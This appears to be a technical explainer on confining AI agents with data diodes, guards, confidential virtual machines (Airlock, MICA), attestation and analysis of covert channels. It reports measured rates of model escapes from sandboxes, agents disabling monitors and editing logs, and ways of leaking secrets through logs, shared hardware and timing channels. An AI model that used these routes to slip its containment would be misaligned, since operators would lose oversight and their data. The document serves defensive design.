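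This difference matters most against an agent that can find unknown flaws. Story and den Besten note that AI is already speeding up their discovery. An agent that took over the computers at both ends of a diode still could not send data backwards through it.

The guarantee covers only that link. In Story and den Besten's laboratory, an ordinary network cable also connected the two test computers so that one could control the other during experiments. That was sensible for a test, but a similar maintenance cable in a real deployment would make the diode pointless.

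The direction of a diode determines what it protects. A diode that only lets data in keeps a system's secrets inside, even after an attacker takes over the system. One that only lets data out prevents outsiders from tampering with the system. These arguments are formalized in two classic security models, Bell-LaPadula for secrecy and Biba for integrity. Partial isolation mainly needs to keep data from leaving, so an inward-pointing diode is the natural choice.

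### Sending without acknowledgements

Most network software depends on replies. TCP opens each connection with an exchange of messages and resends whatever the receiver does not acknowledge, so it cannot work across a diode. Senders use UDP instead, which does not require replies. A sender also normally needs a reply to find the receiver's hardware address, so an administrator may have to enter the address by hand.

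Ordinary programs can't easily adapt to this, so operators put extra software on both sides. The glossary entry for NIST's *unidirectional gateway* describes a combination of one-way hardware with software that copies databases and imitates servers and devices. A file might cross such a gateway as follows:

1. A program on the sending side accepts the file over an ordinary connection and confirms that it has arrived there.
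2. It splits the file into numbered packets, adds some redundancy and sends them through the diode at a limited speed.
3. A program on the receiving side puts the packets in order and compares the file's hash with one that the sender included.
4. If the hashes match, a server on the receiving side offers the file to the computers there.

The confirmation in step 1 shows only that the file reached the near side. If the check in step 3 fails, the receiver cannot request another copy, so the sender has to include enough redundancy in advance.

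Suppose a file takes 10,000 packets and each packet has a one in 10,000 chance of getting lost. Sent once, the whole file arrives only about 37% of the time. If the sender transmits every packet twice, a packet is missing only when both copies are lost, and the file arrives about 99.99% of the time:

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad (1-0.0001^2)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.9999$$

This assumes that losses are independent, but Story and den Besten found that they came in clusters of up to 80 packets. If a sender transmits each packet twice in a row, a cluster that size can destroy both copies of about 40 packets. Their program, pydiode, sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, so even 100 consecutive losses leave one copy of every packet.

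Repetition doubles the traffic. *Forward error correction* usually adds less. The sender adds packets calculated from the data, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct missing ones. UDPcast, an open-source program, can add 16 of these extra packets to every 128 data packets, which increases traffic by 12.5%. The researchers found that setting unreliable at every speed they tried. Another program, lidi, adds 2% by default. Its default settings were also unreliable, but the researchers found others that worked, and with those it was the fastest reliable program they tested.

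In Linux tests of a simple program the researchers wrote, 99.99% of lost packets disappeared because the receiving software read them too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Netcat, a common networking tool with no protection against loss, completed 93.89% of 10,000 transfers of one gigabit each. The researchers' program completed all 10,000 when it sent large packets at no more than 500 megabits a second and wrote out the data in a separate thread, so that writing never interrupted reading. When one thread did both jobs, slowing the transfers from full speed to 500 megabits a second reduced the success rate from 99.61% to 32.62%. Anyone who builds a cheap diode therefore has to test the software at the speed they plan to use.

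### The Pump

Some senders need confirmation that their messages arrived. If one database keeps a copy of another, for example, a single lost update leaves the copy wrong. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a compromise, a device called the Pump. It carries messages from a less sensitive system, Low, to a more sensitive one, High, and returns acknowledgements to Low.

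An acknowledgement with no content can still leak information, because Low can measure when it arrives. If High controls the delay, a program there can signal to a partner on Low by replying sooner or later. An operator could prevent this by allowing very few acknowledgements, but that would slow down all the honest traffic. The Pump separates the two sides with a buffer:

1. Low sends a message. If the buffer has room, the Pump stores the message and prepares its own acknowledgement.
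2. The Pump delivers the message to High and deletes it once High confirms receipt. It never forwards High's confirmation.
3. The Pump acknowledges Low's message after a random delay. It adjusts the average delay so that Low's waiting time roughly matches High's recent average response time.

Honest users lose little speed, since Low could not keep sending faster than High accepts messages anyway. The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If the delays had a maximum, any longer wait could only have come from High and would be an unambiguous signal.

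High has direct control over Low's waiting time only when the buffer is full, because the Pump must then wait for High to take a message before it can accept another. Let $O$ be the fixed time that Low needs to send a message and receive its acknowledgement, and $n$ the number of messages the buffer holds. Kang and Moskowitz give these worst-case limits on the capacity of the hidden channel:

$$C_{\text{no random delay}} \leq \frac{1}{O} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{random delay}} \leq \frac{1}{nO}$$

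If $O$ is one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits a second to 10.

The factor of $n$ comes from the averaging. High has to respond slowly for the buffer to fill, but slow responses raise the average, and the Pump then makes Low wait longer. If High speeds up to bring the average down, it empties the buffer. Kang and Moskowitz concluded that a clear signal would take at least as long as the whole run of responses being averaged, which they assumed to be at least $n$ responses long.

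High could also try to signal by shifting the average itself. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse this case, but wrote that they "feel" the bound still holds. Their later simulations showed that a standard queueing model gave overly optimistic buffer sizes when Low sends in bursts and High is sometimes busy. The laboratory built the Pump, but in their history of the project, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck report difficulties manufacturing and certifying it.

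Over a full day, an agent sending ten bits a second can also leak 864,000 bits, enough for more than 3,000 secret keys of 256 bits each. A plain diode allows no return signal through the link, so it is better for importing software packages, where the sender can repeat the transfer and nobody needs an immediate receipt.

### Guards and cross-domain systems

A *guard* checks whether data is harmful or secret, which neither a diode nor the Pump does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes a guard as a network proxy that also filters data, typically when data leaves a network. A *cross-domain solution* combines guards, diodes and other controls to connect networks with different levels of trust.

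| Control | What can travel back to the sender | Does it inspect content? |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Usually replies, and more if someone changes the rule | In some products |
| Diode | Nothing | No |
| Pump | Acknowledgements with randomised timing | No |
| Guard | Whatever its design and checks allow | Yes |

When a document enters a sensitive network, a guard typically ends the incoming connection, takes the file apart and removes everything the file format doesn't allow. It then builds a clean file, checks it against a description of what it should contain, and sends it on over a new connection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends converting files to another format where possible, because this can destroy malicious content that a virus scanner would not recognise.

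Exports need different checks because the main danger is leaked secrets. A guard can read a message's classification label and hold the message for a person to approve, but the Australian guidance warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the volume grows. It also says that a system handling complex data can only reduce how much data hidden channels can carry, because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in a valid file. A guard on an agent's outgoing reports has the same weakness as a broker that permits free text, since the agent can hide data in messages that pass the checks.

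Official advice differs on two-way connections. The Australian guidance describes a common design with two diodes, one for each direction, and separate filters on each path. The NCSC calls a diode in each direction an "anti-pattern" if software on the trusted side processes the untrusted content and manages both flows, because malicious input could take over that software and send data out through the outgoing diode. To count the design as cross-domain, the NCSC expects hardware to check at least the structure of untrusted content before any software on the trusted side reads it. The NCSC's stricter view is right for agents, because untrusted text can take over an agent.

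The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) also says that a single appliance between two networks cannot remove the risk, and asks designers to consider each data flow from end to end. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC now describes a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones, and is retiring its older import and export patterns.

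### Importing packages for the three agents

These agencies wrote their guidance mainly for government, military and industrial networks. Applying it to AI agents is an inference, though the question of where data can flow is the same.

In the earlier example, the coder and tester install packages from a mirror that can reach the internet. A designer could split the mirror into a download job outside the boundary and a simple file server that the agents can reach. The download job collects an approved set of packages and sends it to the file server through an inward diode. The coder's path to the internet through the mirror then ends at the file server. Agents that took over the file server would have no internet connection to use, unlike OpenAI's agents, which took over a package service and used its connection.

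The outside job has to send everything the agents might need, because they cannot request a missing package through the diode. At 500 megabits a second, a 100-gigabyte snapshot takes about 27 minutes to send once, or 53 minutes with every packet repeated. Either time is acceptable for a daily or weekly update. A list of missing packages for the next update still needs the review described earlier.

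A diode also lets malicious packages in. A package might contain harmful code, or a description with planted instructions for the coder. Neither could send anything out through the import link, but they could still ruin the agents' work or direct the agents to another outgoing path. The Australian guidance lists among its main threats an attacker sending in malware to leak data through such a path.

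Guards are less effective with software than with documents. A guard can rebuild a text document in another format without losing its meaning, but altering a program may break it. The guard can still reject unexpected file types and check each package's hash, but a matching hash doesn't help if the approved version was already malicious. The operator should therefore also test new packages in a separate sandbox with no secrets and no outgoing link.

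A hosted model doesn't fit this design because the agents have to send it prompts and receive answers. A diode in each direction would still leave a two-way connection. For hardware to enforce the boundary, the model has to run inside it. The operator can bring in the model's files through the same inward diode as the packages.

### Exporting logs

Operators also want to know what their agents are doing, and a diode that points outward can carry logs to them. The hardware lets nothing return, so an attacker who breaks into the monitoring system cannot send commands back through the link to the agents' environment. But the link is still egress, and the diode does nothing to stop secrets from leaving through it.

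If the operator exports the broker's full message records, the planner can send information out just by writing to the coder, because the broker logs the message and an outside reader can read the log. This breaks the second requirement even when the broker and the diode work correctly. A log stream of one megabit a second carries 10.8 gigabytes a day, so the planner would hardly need to limit how much it sends.

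The diode prevents the reader of the logs from replying through the one-way link, but it doesn't limit where the reader sends their contents. A person might paste part of a log into an outside service, or a log viewer might open a URL automatically. If another AI agent with internet access reads the logs, text planted in them could persuade it to pass information on.

Putting the log readers inside the boundary is safer. The outward diode then leads from the agents' network to a separate monitoring network that has no internet connection. The NCSC recommends a similar use, in which a diode carries hard-to-inspect logs into an isolated security monitoring system. Analysts can work with the full records there, and the monitoring network cannot send messages back to the agents through the diode.

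If some information has to go further, it can be sent as a short report in a fixed format. A status with eight possible values, sent once an hour on a fixed schedule, carries at most 72 bits a day. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, advises agencies to monitor the volume of data crossing a diode, because a sudden change may reveal an attack. Such monitoring would detect an agent that suddenly filled the logs, but not one that hid a few bits in entries of normal size.

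An outward diode also prevents the monitoring team from stopping the agents over the same link. The NCSC suggests that, during an incident, a site may be able to keep its one-way telemetry running while it cuts other connections, so operators can still see what is happening inside. The operators need a separate way to stop the agents, such as a power control that the agents cannot reach.

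## Separate virtual machines and hardware-enforced groups

A diode separates two computers, but most agents share a computer with other agents and often with the filter that restricts them. The software and hardware that keep them apart differ in how much they share with the host, which determines what an agent gains by breaking out.

### What each layer shares with the host

Besides ordinary containers and virtual machines, operators can use a *user-space kernel* such as gVisor, which handles most of the agent's system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel. They can also use a *microVM*, a small virtual machine such as Firecracker. It leaves out most of a full virtual machine's simulated devices, because each device adds code that an agent could attack.

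A *confidential virtual machine* is also protected from its host. The processor and a small layer of trusted firmware stop the host from reading or changing the machine's memory, even after an attacker has taken over the host's operating system.

| Layer | What it shares with the host | What an agent controls if it breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host and the other containers on it |
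| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, through fewer calls | A process on the host, from which it can attack the kernel |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor, part of which usually runs in the host's kernel | The hypervisor's process, or the whole host |
| Confidential virtual machine | The hypervisor, the processor and the trusted firmware | Possibly the host, but not the memory of other confidential machines |

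Confidential virtual machines help contain an agent because the filter can run in a second confidential machine, where an agent that has taken over the host can't alter it. Putting the agent in a confidential machine does not by itself contain it better. Chip makers designed these machines to protect customers' data from cloud providers, and an agent inside one can still send data through any network device the host supplies.

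Small virtual machines are easier to justify because the hypervisor still separates the agent from the host. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes such a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, adds that the virtual machine's stripped-down kernel leaves less to attack. The paper makes more cautious claims about macOS's built-in sandbox, which shares the host's kernel but enforces its rules inside that kernel. Which of the two is safer depends on the attack the operator expects, and the paper leaves that comparison to later research.

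### How often models escape

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested models on 18 tasks. In each task, they left a known type of weakness in or around a container and told the agent to read a file outside it. They ran each container inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still inside the virtual machine. Each model had five attempts at every task.

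GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. On medium-difficulty tasks, both leading models succeeded 40% of the time, and no model solved any task in the two hardest groups. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had escaped at least once in every task, though with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding.

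These rates don't predict how often an agent would escape from a patched, well-configured container, because every task had a weakness to find. But configuring a container well is hard. Models found four unintended ways out, even though the researchers were trying to leave exactly one. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford hundreds.

Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They also cite NCSC advice to use a hypervisor as a minimum and put a container inside it to remove further permissions.

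Hypervisors can also fail to contain an agent. Trail of Bits, a security company, reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times. When it attacked Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, it could only crash the computer. OpenAI says its own red-teaming agents have found escapes from hardened virtual machines. A small virtual machine is still the best widely available choice, but the design should also limit the damage if an agent gets out.

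### Where to put the enforcer

A component's *compromise domain* is everything that an attacker controls after taking over that component. An agent can disable a filter, steal credentials or edit logs that are in its compromise domain. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites audits which found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

Most products run the enforcer on the host, outside the agent's sandbox. There, it keeps working whatever the agent does inside the sandbox, but not if the agent escapes to the host. Putting the agent and the enforcer in one confidential virtual machine protects both from the host, but an agent that takes over that machine's kernel also controls the enforcer.

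Some processors can run a monitor in a more privileged layer of the agent's own virtual machine. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits of this approach. It allows only a few compartments, three besides the monitor on Intel's version. The monitor also controls only its own virtual machine, so it can't restrict what happens to data after another machine receives it.

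Airlock, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. An agent that takes over its virtual machine or the host still gains no control over the supervisor, provided that the processor and firmware work correctly.

### Airlock, step by step

Airlock adapts OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents under a supervisor, to confidential machines based on an Arm design. The two machines start as follows:

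1. Each machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by its *measurement*, a hash of the software and settings it started with.
2. If the policies agree and the measurements match, the firmware opens a block of memory that only these two machines can use. It also removes all memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and prevents it from sharing any more.
3. The user gives the supervisor a list of permitted network destinations, a list of permitted file paths and the credentials that the agent needs.
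4. The agent starts in a container inside its own machine, with the supervisor's machine serving its network and file requests.

When the agent tries to open an encrypted web connection, a helper program in its machine sends the request through the shared memory. The supervisor compares the request with the policy. Before any connection opens, the supervisor's machine adds a record to a remote ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and waits for a receipt. It then connects through its own network card, replaces a placeholder credential with the real one and relays the data.

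File requests take a similar route. The supervisor's machine owns the disk, including the part that holds the agent's operating system, and checks each request it receives against the list of paths. It also records file requests, but they don't have to wait for the ledger.

If the agent breaks out of its container and takes over its machine's kernel, it can stop the helper or forge requests. It still can't reach any new destinations, because the supervisor treats every request from that machine as untrusted and accepts no incoming connections from it. The agent also has no second network device to switch to.

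An agent that goes on to take over the host is harder to contain. It still can't read the credentials or change the policy, but it can deny the supervisor processor time and use any of the host's network connections. If an agent bypasses the supervisor to reach the network, Airlock guarantees only that the user's credentials stay protected. Operators therefore still need a filter beyond the host, such as OpenAI's second network layer.

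If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, the policy no longer restrains anything, but the ledger preserves the earlier records. The attacker could erase only the records of the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups. New encrypted connections are always recorded because they have to wait for the receipt.

### What Airlock costs

Two virtual machines normally notify each other through the host. Airlock's firmware delivers these signals directly, which cuts the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds. Large transfers are slower than they would be inside a single machine.

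| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two machines | 38.5 µs, through the host | 9.9 µs |
| 64-byte message and echo | 35.3 µs, within one machine | 30.9 µs |
| 256-kilobyte message and echo | 171.8 µs, within one machine | 374.5 µs |
| Complete agent task | 85.7 s, in one confidential machine | 91.4 s |

Socket throughput, the rate at which two programs can exchange a long stream of data, was 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in one machine. The slowest result was 4.1 gigabits a second, still faster than the 2.5 that the test computer's network card can handle. Most file operations took at most 14% longer, but small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue took 2.5 times as long.

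The last row of the table averages 12 tasks that Abdollahi and colleagues ran six times on each system. Airlock added 33% to the time spent on local work, but only 7% to the total, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. The ledger brought the average to 95 seconds. A task opened about 15 new encrypted connections, and each waited about a quarter of a second for its receipt.

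These figures come from a prototype on a Radxa development board. No commercial processor with Arm's confidential machines was available, so software on the board imitated the missing hardware. The timings are approximate as a result, and the board lacks the memory checks that the security argument depends on. The researchers tested the functions separately in an emulator and argued that the design is secure, but they reported no attempts to attack the prototype. Moving it to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation.

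Airlock also doesn't control what happens beyond a permitted destination, so the coder could still reach the internet through a connected package mirror. The coder's policy has to restrict the mirror's connections as well to close that path.

### Groups with fixed channels

MICA, which *Sharing is caring* described in March, extends the firmware so that confidential virtual machines can communicate only through channels that their policies declare. Airlock uses MICA to pair its two machines, but MICA can also group more than two, even if their owners don't trust each other's software.

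A machine's policy lists its *peers*, the other machines it deals with, and its channels. For each peer, it can require a particular measurement and sets two yes-or-no properties:

- *Gateway* determines whether the peer may share memory with the host. A gateway can reach the outside world, and other machines can't do so through shared memory.
- *Strict* determines whether the policy must list all of the peer's channels. A strict peer can't have a connection that the policy leaves out.

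The policy specifies the size of each block of shared memory and who may read or write it. It also covers events that pass control from a machine to the host, such as calls and errors, because a program could use them as signals. The firmware blocks each such event by default, but it can instead allow the event or remove information from it.

A machine starts without these restrictions, since it needs the host's help to boot, and then joins a group in four steps:

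1. It gives its policy to the firmware, which stops the host from changing the machine's memory layout.
2. The firmware removes any memory shared with the host that the policy does not permit.
3. Starting from the new machine, the firmware follows each channel to a peer, checks that the policies on both sides agree, and adds that peer's channels to the list to check. It continues until it has checked every channel it can reach.
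4. If everything agrees, the firmware opens the channels. Otherwise it shuts the new machine down. Nobody can change an accepted policy.

The check in step 3 closely matches the two requirements of partial isolation. The policies declare the connections that the work needs, which covers the first. For the second, which rules out paths to the outside, let $R(a)$ be the set containing agent $a$'s machine and all machines that can receive information from it along permitted channels, and let $G$ be the set of gateways. As far as the channels that MICA controls are concerned, the second requirement holds if

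$$R(a) \cap G = \varnothing$$

Every gateway in the set needs a filter that the operator trusts. This is Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only programs that are confined or trusted. Al Sadi and colleagues describe their work as a modern approach to his confinement problem. MICA enforces the rule without anyone having to trust the agents, the tools or the model.

### The repair team as a group

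For the team of three agents, the design could put the planner, coder, tester, broker, package server and language model in six separate confidential machines. They need eight channels: one between each agent and the broker, one between each agent and the model, and one each for the coder and tester to get packages from the package server. None of the six is a gateway. The package server can load its files before it submits its policy, after which it loses its connection to the host.

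Suppose the package server's owner later restarts it with a policy that makes it a gateway, so it can fetch missing packages. The coder's policy forbids this, so the firmware refuses the restarted server and shuts it down. The planner has no channel to the server, but if the planner's policy marks the other machines as strict, that policy must also describe the server and can forbid the same connection.

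Without a gateway, a group cannot send its attestation to an outside user. The designer could add a gateway that writes to memory the agents can only read, much like an inward diode. Al Sadi and colleagues use one-way channels in a video-checking system, where each stage reads from the previous one and writes to the next. The agents' finished work would still need a controlled way out.

Policies can also be too loose. MICA lets a service accept machines that aren't listed in its policy, up to a chosen number or without limit. This suits a shared network proxy, but two separate teams that connect to the same proxy join the same group. That may break the third requirement, which forbids paths between separate runs, so it is safest to give each team its own proxy.

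A guard examines only what passes through the channel it is placed on. In one of the paper's examples, a guard examines everything that passes between an agent and a local model, but the agent has a separate channel to a network gateway, so the guard never examines what the agent sends there. To inspect that outgoing text, a designer would have to put a guard on the gateway channel.

MICA adds little overhead once a group has started. Its channels carried messages 2.5 to 14.5 times faster than encrypted communication through the host's memory, because the data doesn't need encryption. Virtual machines took 2 to 4% longer to boot, and checking a policy took about 1.5 seconds. Like Airlock, MICA ran on an emulated version of Arm's design. All the virtual machines in a group have to be on one computer, so MICA can't enclose a team of agents spread across a cluster or a model too large for a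 single host.

### What attestation establishes

*Attestation* is signed evidence from a machine's hardware and firmware about what the machine loaded. A verifier, such as a user about to hand over confidential data, sends a fresh random value and receives a report that includes it, so nobody can reuse an old report. Ordinary attestation covers one machine's starting software. MICA's *group attestation* also covers every connected machine, its policy, and which channels are active. The researchers timed group attestation only for two machines, which took 246 milliseconds, and three, which took 598.

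With that report, the verifier can check for forbidden paths before supplying any secrets. A machine can communicate freely with the host until it submits its policy, so a secret supplied too early could leak before the restrictions begin.

A valid report doesn't establish that the software is free of flaws or that no attacker has taken it over since it started, and it doesn't cover code that an agent writes later. These gaps matter little for most machines in a MICA group, because their permitted channels limit them whatever they run, but a flaw in a gateway's filter opens the boundary while the report remains valid. A report on the channels also wouldn't reveal changes the gateway makes to its filter rules during operation. Airlock's ledger helps by recording each policy that the supervisor loads.

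Attestation also can't show that the policy is sound. If a user permits a public storage site, Airlock will connect the agent to it. Both systems require trust in the processor and its firmware. MICA adds about 3,700 lines (7%) to that firmware. A serious flaw in the firmware could undermine every machine that depends on it.

### Channels that remain open

Neither system closes every path for hidden signals. In Airlock, the agent's machine still passes control to the host when it uses certain settings of its simulated devices. If an accomplice controls the host, the agent could signal through the values it writes to those settings or when it writes them. On current Arm designs, the host may also be able to tell that the two machines are signaling each other, though not what data they exchange. A newer interrupt controller should remove that leak.

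MICA can block or clean many of these events, and its design allows noise to be added where their timing might carry information. Al Sadi and colleagues call this a best-effort measure. The firmware sometimes has to return control to the host so that one machine can't occupy a processor core forever, and the timing of that return may reveal information.

Both papers also exclude microarchitectural channels, which arise when programs share parts of a processor such as its caches. Airlock excludes performance counters and competition for other shared resources as well. Two machines in a MICA group with no permitted path between them may still run on the same chip, where one can affect how fast the other runs.

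## Hidden signalling between processes on the same machine

Programs that share a computer can affect each other's speed even if no network connection, file or message links them. If one program deliberately varies its activity and another measures the effect, the first can send information to the second without going through a firewall or broker.

### How one process affects another

A *cache* is a small, fast memory for recently used data. Programs that share a cache push each other's data out of it, and must then wait while the processor fetches that data again. Oh and Sasaki (2026) studied a further effect in *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs*, which looks at a proposed cache that saves space by storing two pieces of data in combined form. If the pieces belong to different programs, one program's use of its piece can change how long the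 other program waits. Disks have a similar effect, because the operating system keeps recently read files in memory, so a file opens faster if another program has just read it.

Programs also compete for the *memory controller*, which handles requests to the computer's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on one GPU could slow the memory reads of another GPU that used the same controller, although no direct link joined the two. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues, 2025) examines protections against RowHammer, a fault in memory chips in which heavy use of one row corrupts neighbouring rows. These protections briefly block access to memory while they refresh the rows at risk,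 so one program's activity can delay another's.

GPUs contain many shared parts. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) measured competition for the unit that loads data from memory. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) measured delays on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied an Nvidia product that joins a processor to a GPU and moves heavily used data into the GPU's own memory. The product's hardware counts memory accesses to decide what to move, and everyone using the GPU shares those counters.

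The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 standard for secure computers, divides hidden channels into two types. According to its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a *storage channel* lets one process write, directly or indirectly, to a storage location that another process reads. In a *timing channel*, one process changes its use of the system and another notices a difference in response time. For example, two programs use a storage channel if one fills a disk and the other checks how much space is left. They use a timing channel if the second program notices only that the disk has slowed.

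Wray (1992) questioned this division and discussed channels that do not clearly fit either type. The counters in PAGE404 are a recent example, because one program changes a stored value and the other detects the result from the speed of its own memory. A designer who looks only for shared values, or only for shared delays, could miss this channel.

The same hardware often allows both covert channels, which have a cooperating sender, and side channels, which do not. Song and colleagues used the memory controller to pass data between two cooperating programs. They also used it to estimate, from another GPU, the length of a language model's answers and, for some models, to tell whether the model had refused a request.

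### Where hidden signals matter

Agents that are already allowed to exchange messages gain little from a hidden channel, apart from avoiding the broker's checks and records. The channel is more dangerous between groups that should have no contact, such as agents on unrelated tasks. It can also connect an isolated agent to a neighbour with internet access:

isolated agent → shared hardware → neighbour → internet

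A covert channel to a neighbouring process breaks the rule against any route to the outside, even if every firewall and proxy works correctly. But it needs a neighbour that cooperates, such as another copy of the same model, a misled agent, or a program that an attacker controls. An ordinary web server on the same computer would not be set up to read the signal.

Some secure designs place an isolated agent beside a component with network access. Airlock runs the agent on the same host as its supervisor, which has network access and holds the user's credentials. An honest supervisor won't relay hidden signals, but the agent might still try to learn a credential through a side channel. Han and Talbot recovered a complete 128-bit encryption key from the timing of a GPU program. However, they worked in a clean setting with direct timing measurements, and one of their two methods needed 25 million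 samples, so their result does not show that an agent could do the same to Airlock.

### Calculating capacity

Researchers usually report a *raw rate*, the number of bits sent each second, and the share of those bits that arrive wrong. Bostancı and colleagues use a common formula to combine the two:

$$C = R\,(1-H(e))$$

$$H(e) = e\log_2\frac{1}{e}+(1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$$

Here $C$ is the channel capacity, $R$ is the raw rate and $e$ is the probability that a bit is wrong. The *binary entropy* $H(e)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit is wrong. It is 0 when no bits are wrong and 1 when half of them are, because the receiver could then do as well by guessing at random.

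Zhang and colleagues reached 70.59 kilobits per second between two GPUs, with an error rate of 4.78%:

$$H(0.0478) \approx 0.277$$

$$C \approx 70.59 \times (1-0.277) \approx 51 \text{ kilobits per second}$$

Fewer than one bit in 20 was wrong, but the errors reduce capacity by about 28% because the receiver cannot identify the wrong bits unless the sender adds redundancy. The figure of 51 is only an estimate because the formula assumes that errors are independent and affect zeros and ones equally. The error rate that Zhang and colleagues measured also counts missing and extra bits, which the formula does not model.

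The formula can mislead someone testing a defence because, as Metere points out, it never shows a channel as fully closed. Even if the receiver learns nothing, it will rarely guess exactly half of a finite set of random bits correctly, and the formula turns any difference from half into a small positive capacity. In a test with 1,000 bits and a raw rate of 70.59 kilobits per second, a completely blocked channel would appear to carry about 50 bits per second on average. Metere instead calculates the *mutual information* between the bits sent and received, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If the receiver's output is always the same, this estimate is exactly zero.

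### Measured rates and leaks

The results below, from 2025 and 2026, cover both covert and side channels. Results given as a rate come from two cooperating programs, and the others describe what an observer learned about a program that was not cooperating.

| Shared part | Boundary crossed | Measured result | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's data-loading unit | Two processes on one GPU | Up to 44.0 Mbit/s, under 1% error | Real | Han and Talbot |
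| Compressed processor cache | Two processes on one processor | 2.9 Mbit/s, 0.98% error | Simulated | Oh and Sasaki |
| NVLink | Two processes on separate GPUs | 70.59 kbit/s, 4.78% error | Real | Zhang and colleagues |
| NVLink | Two virtual machines | Which of 50 3D characters a neighbour was drawing (F1 score 88.57%) | Real | Zhang and colleagues |
| RowHammer protections in memory | Two processes on one computer | Capacities of 38.6 and 48.6 kbit/s | Simulated | Bostancı and colleagues |
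| Counters for moving data | Two partitions of one GPU | 8.5 kbit/s, 1.5% error | Real | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| GPU driver | Two partitions of one GPU | Number of tokens a language model processed, to within 4.6 on average | Real | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Memory controller | Two separate GPUs | 20 bit/s, 0 to 2% error | Real | Song and colleagues |
| Memory controller | Two separate GPUs | Length of a language model's answers (rank correlation 0.99) | Real | Song and colleagues |

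Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. An F1 score combines the completeness and accuracy of identifications, with a maximum of 100%.

In the tests on real GPUs, the hidden channels' data rate fell sharply as the programs shared less hardware. It was 44 megabits per second within one GPU's computing units, 8.5 kilobits per second between partitions of a GPU, and 20 bits per second between separate GPUs without NVLink. The tests used different machines and methods, so these figures don't measure the effect of separation alone, but they suggest that even weak separation can remove much of a channel's capacity.

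Newer hardware isn't necessarily safer. Han and Talbot's best rate rose from 20.0 megabits per second on Nvidia's V100 to 27.0 on the A100 and 44.0 on the H100. They ran a sender and a receiver on every computing unit, and newer GPUs have more units. Ordinary processors can also carry fast signals. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) reports 16.14 megabits per second with a 4.54% error rate, compared with at most 1.41 megabits per second for three earlier channels.

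The simulations show what might happen if manufacturers adopt the features they model. The compressed cache is a research proposal, and the memory protections that Bostancı and colleagues studied are optional in the current DDR5 standard.

Some side-channel results also depend on favourable conditions. Song and colleagues obtained the correlation of 0.99 only when their software could tell where one answer ended and the next began. The software did this in six of nine new runs of three larger models. It failed when the gaps between requests were one second or less.

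### The Orange Book's limits and today's secrets

The Orange Book classed a covert channel as "high" bandwidth above 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also called for administrators to be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

By that standard, every covert-channel rate in the table is high except the 20 bits per second between separate GPUs, and even that is 20 times the rate usually considered acceptable. But a terminal's speed is no longer a useful comparison, because the concern now is how long a channel would take to leak a secret.

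A random 12-character password contains about 79 bits, a 30-kilobyte text document contains 240,000, and one terabyte of model weights contains 8 trillion. The next table shows how long each takes to send at different capacities, some calculated from the measured rates above.

| Capacity | Password | Document | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s, the Orange Book's usual limit | 79 seconds | 2.8 days | 250,000 years |
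| 20 bit/s, separate GPUs | 4 seconds | 3.3 hours | 13,000 years |
| 100 bit/s, the start of "high" | 0.8 seconds | 40 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 7.5 kbit/s, partitions of one GPU | 0.01 seconds | 32 seconds | 34 years |
| 51 kbit/s, NVLink | 0.002 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 years |
| 40 Mbit/s, one shared GPU | Less than 0.001 seconds | 0.006 seconds | 2.3 days |

An agent could steal a password through any of these channels, though most are too slow for stealing a large model. Replacing secret keys frequently helps only a little, because an agent can leak a complete 256-bit key within an hour at about 0.07 bits per second, which is below even the Orange Book's threshold for auditing.

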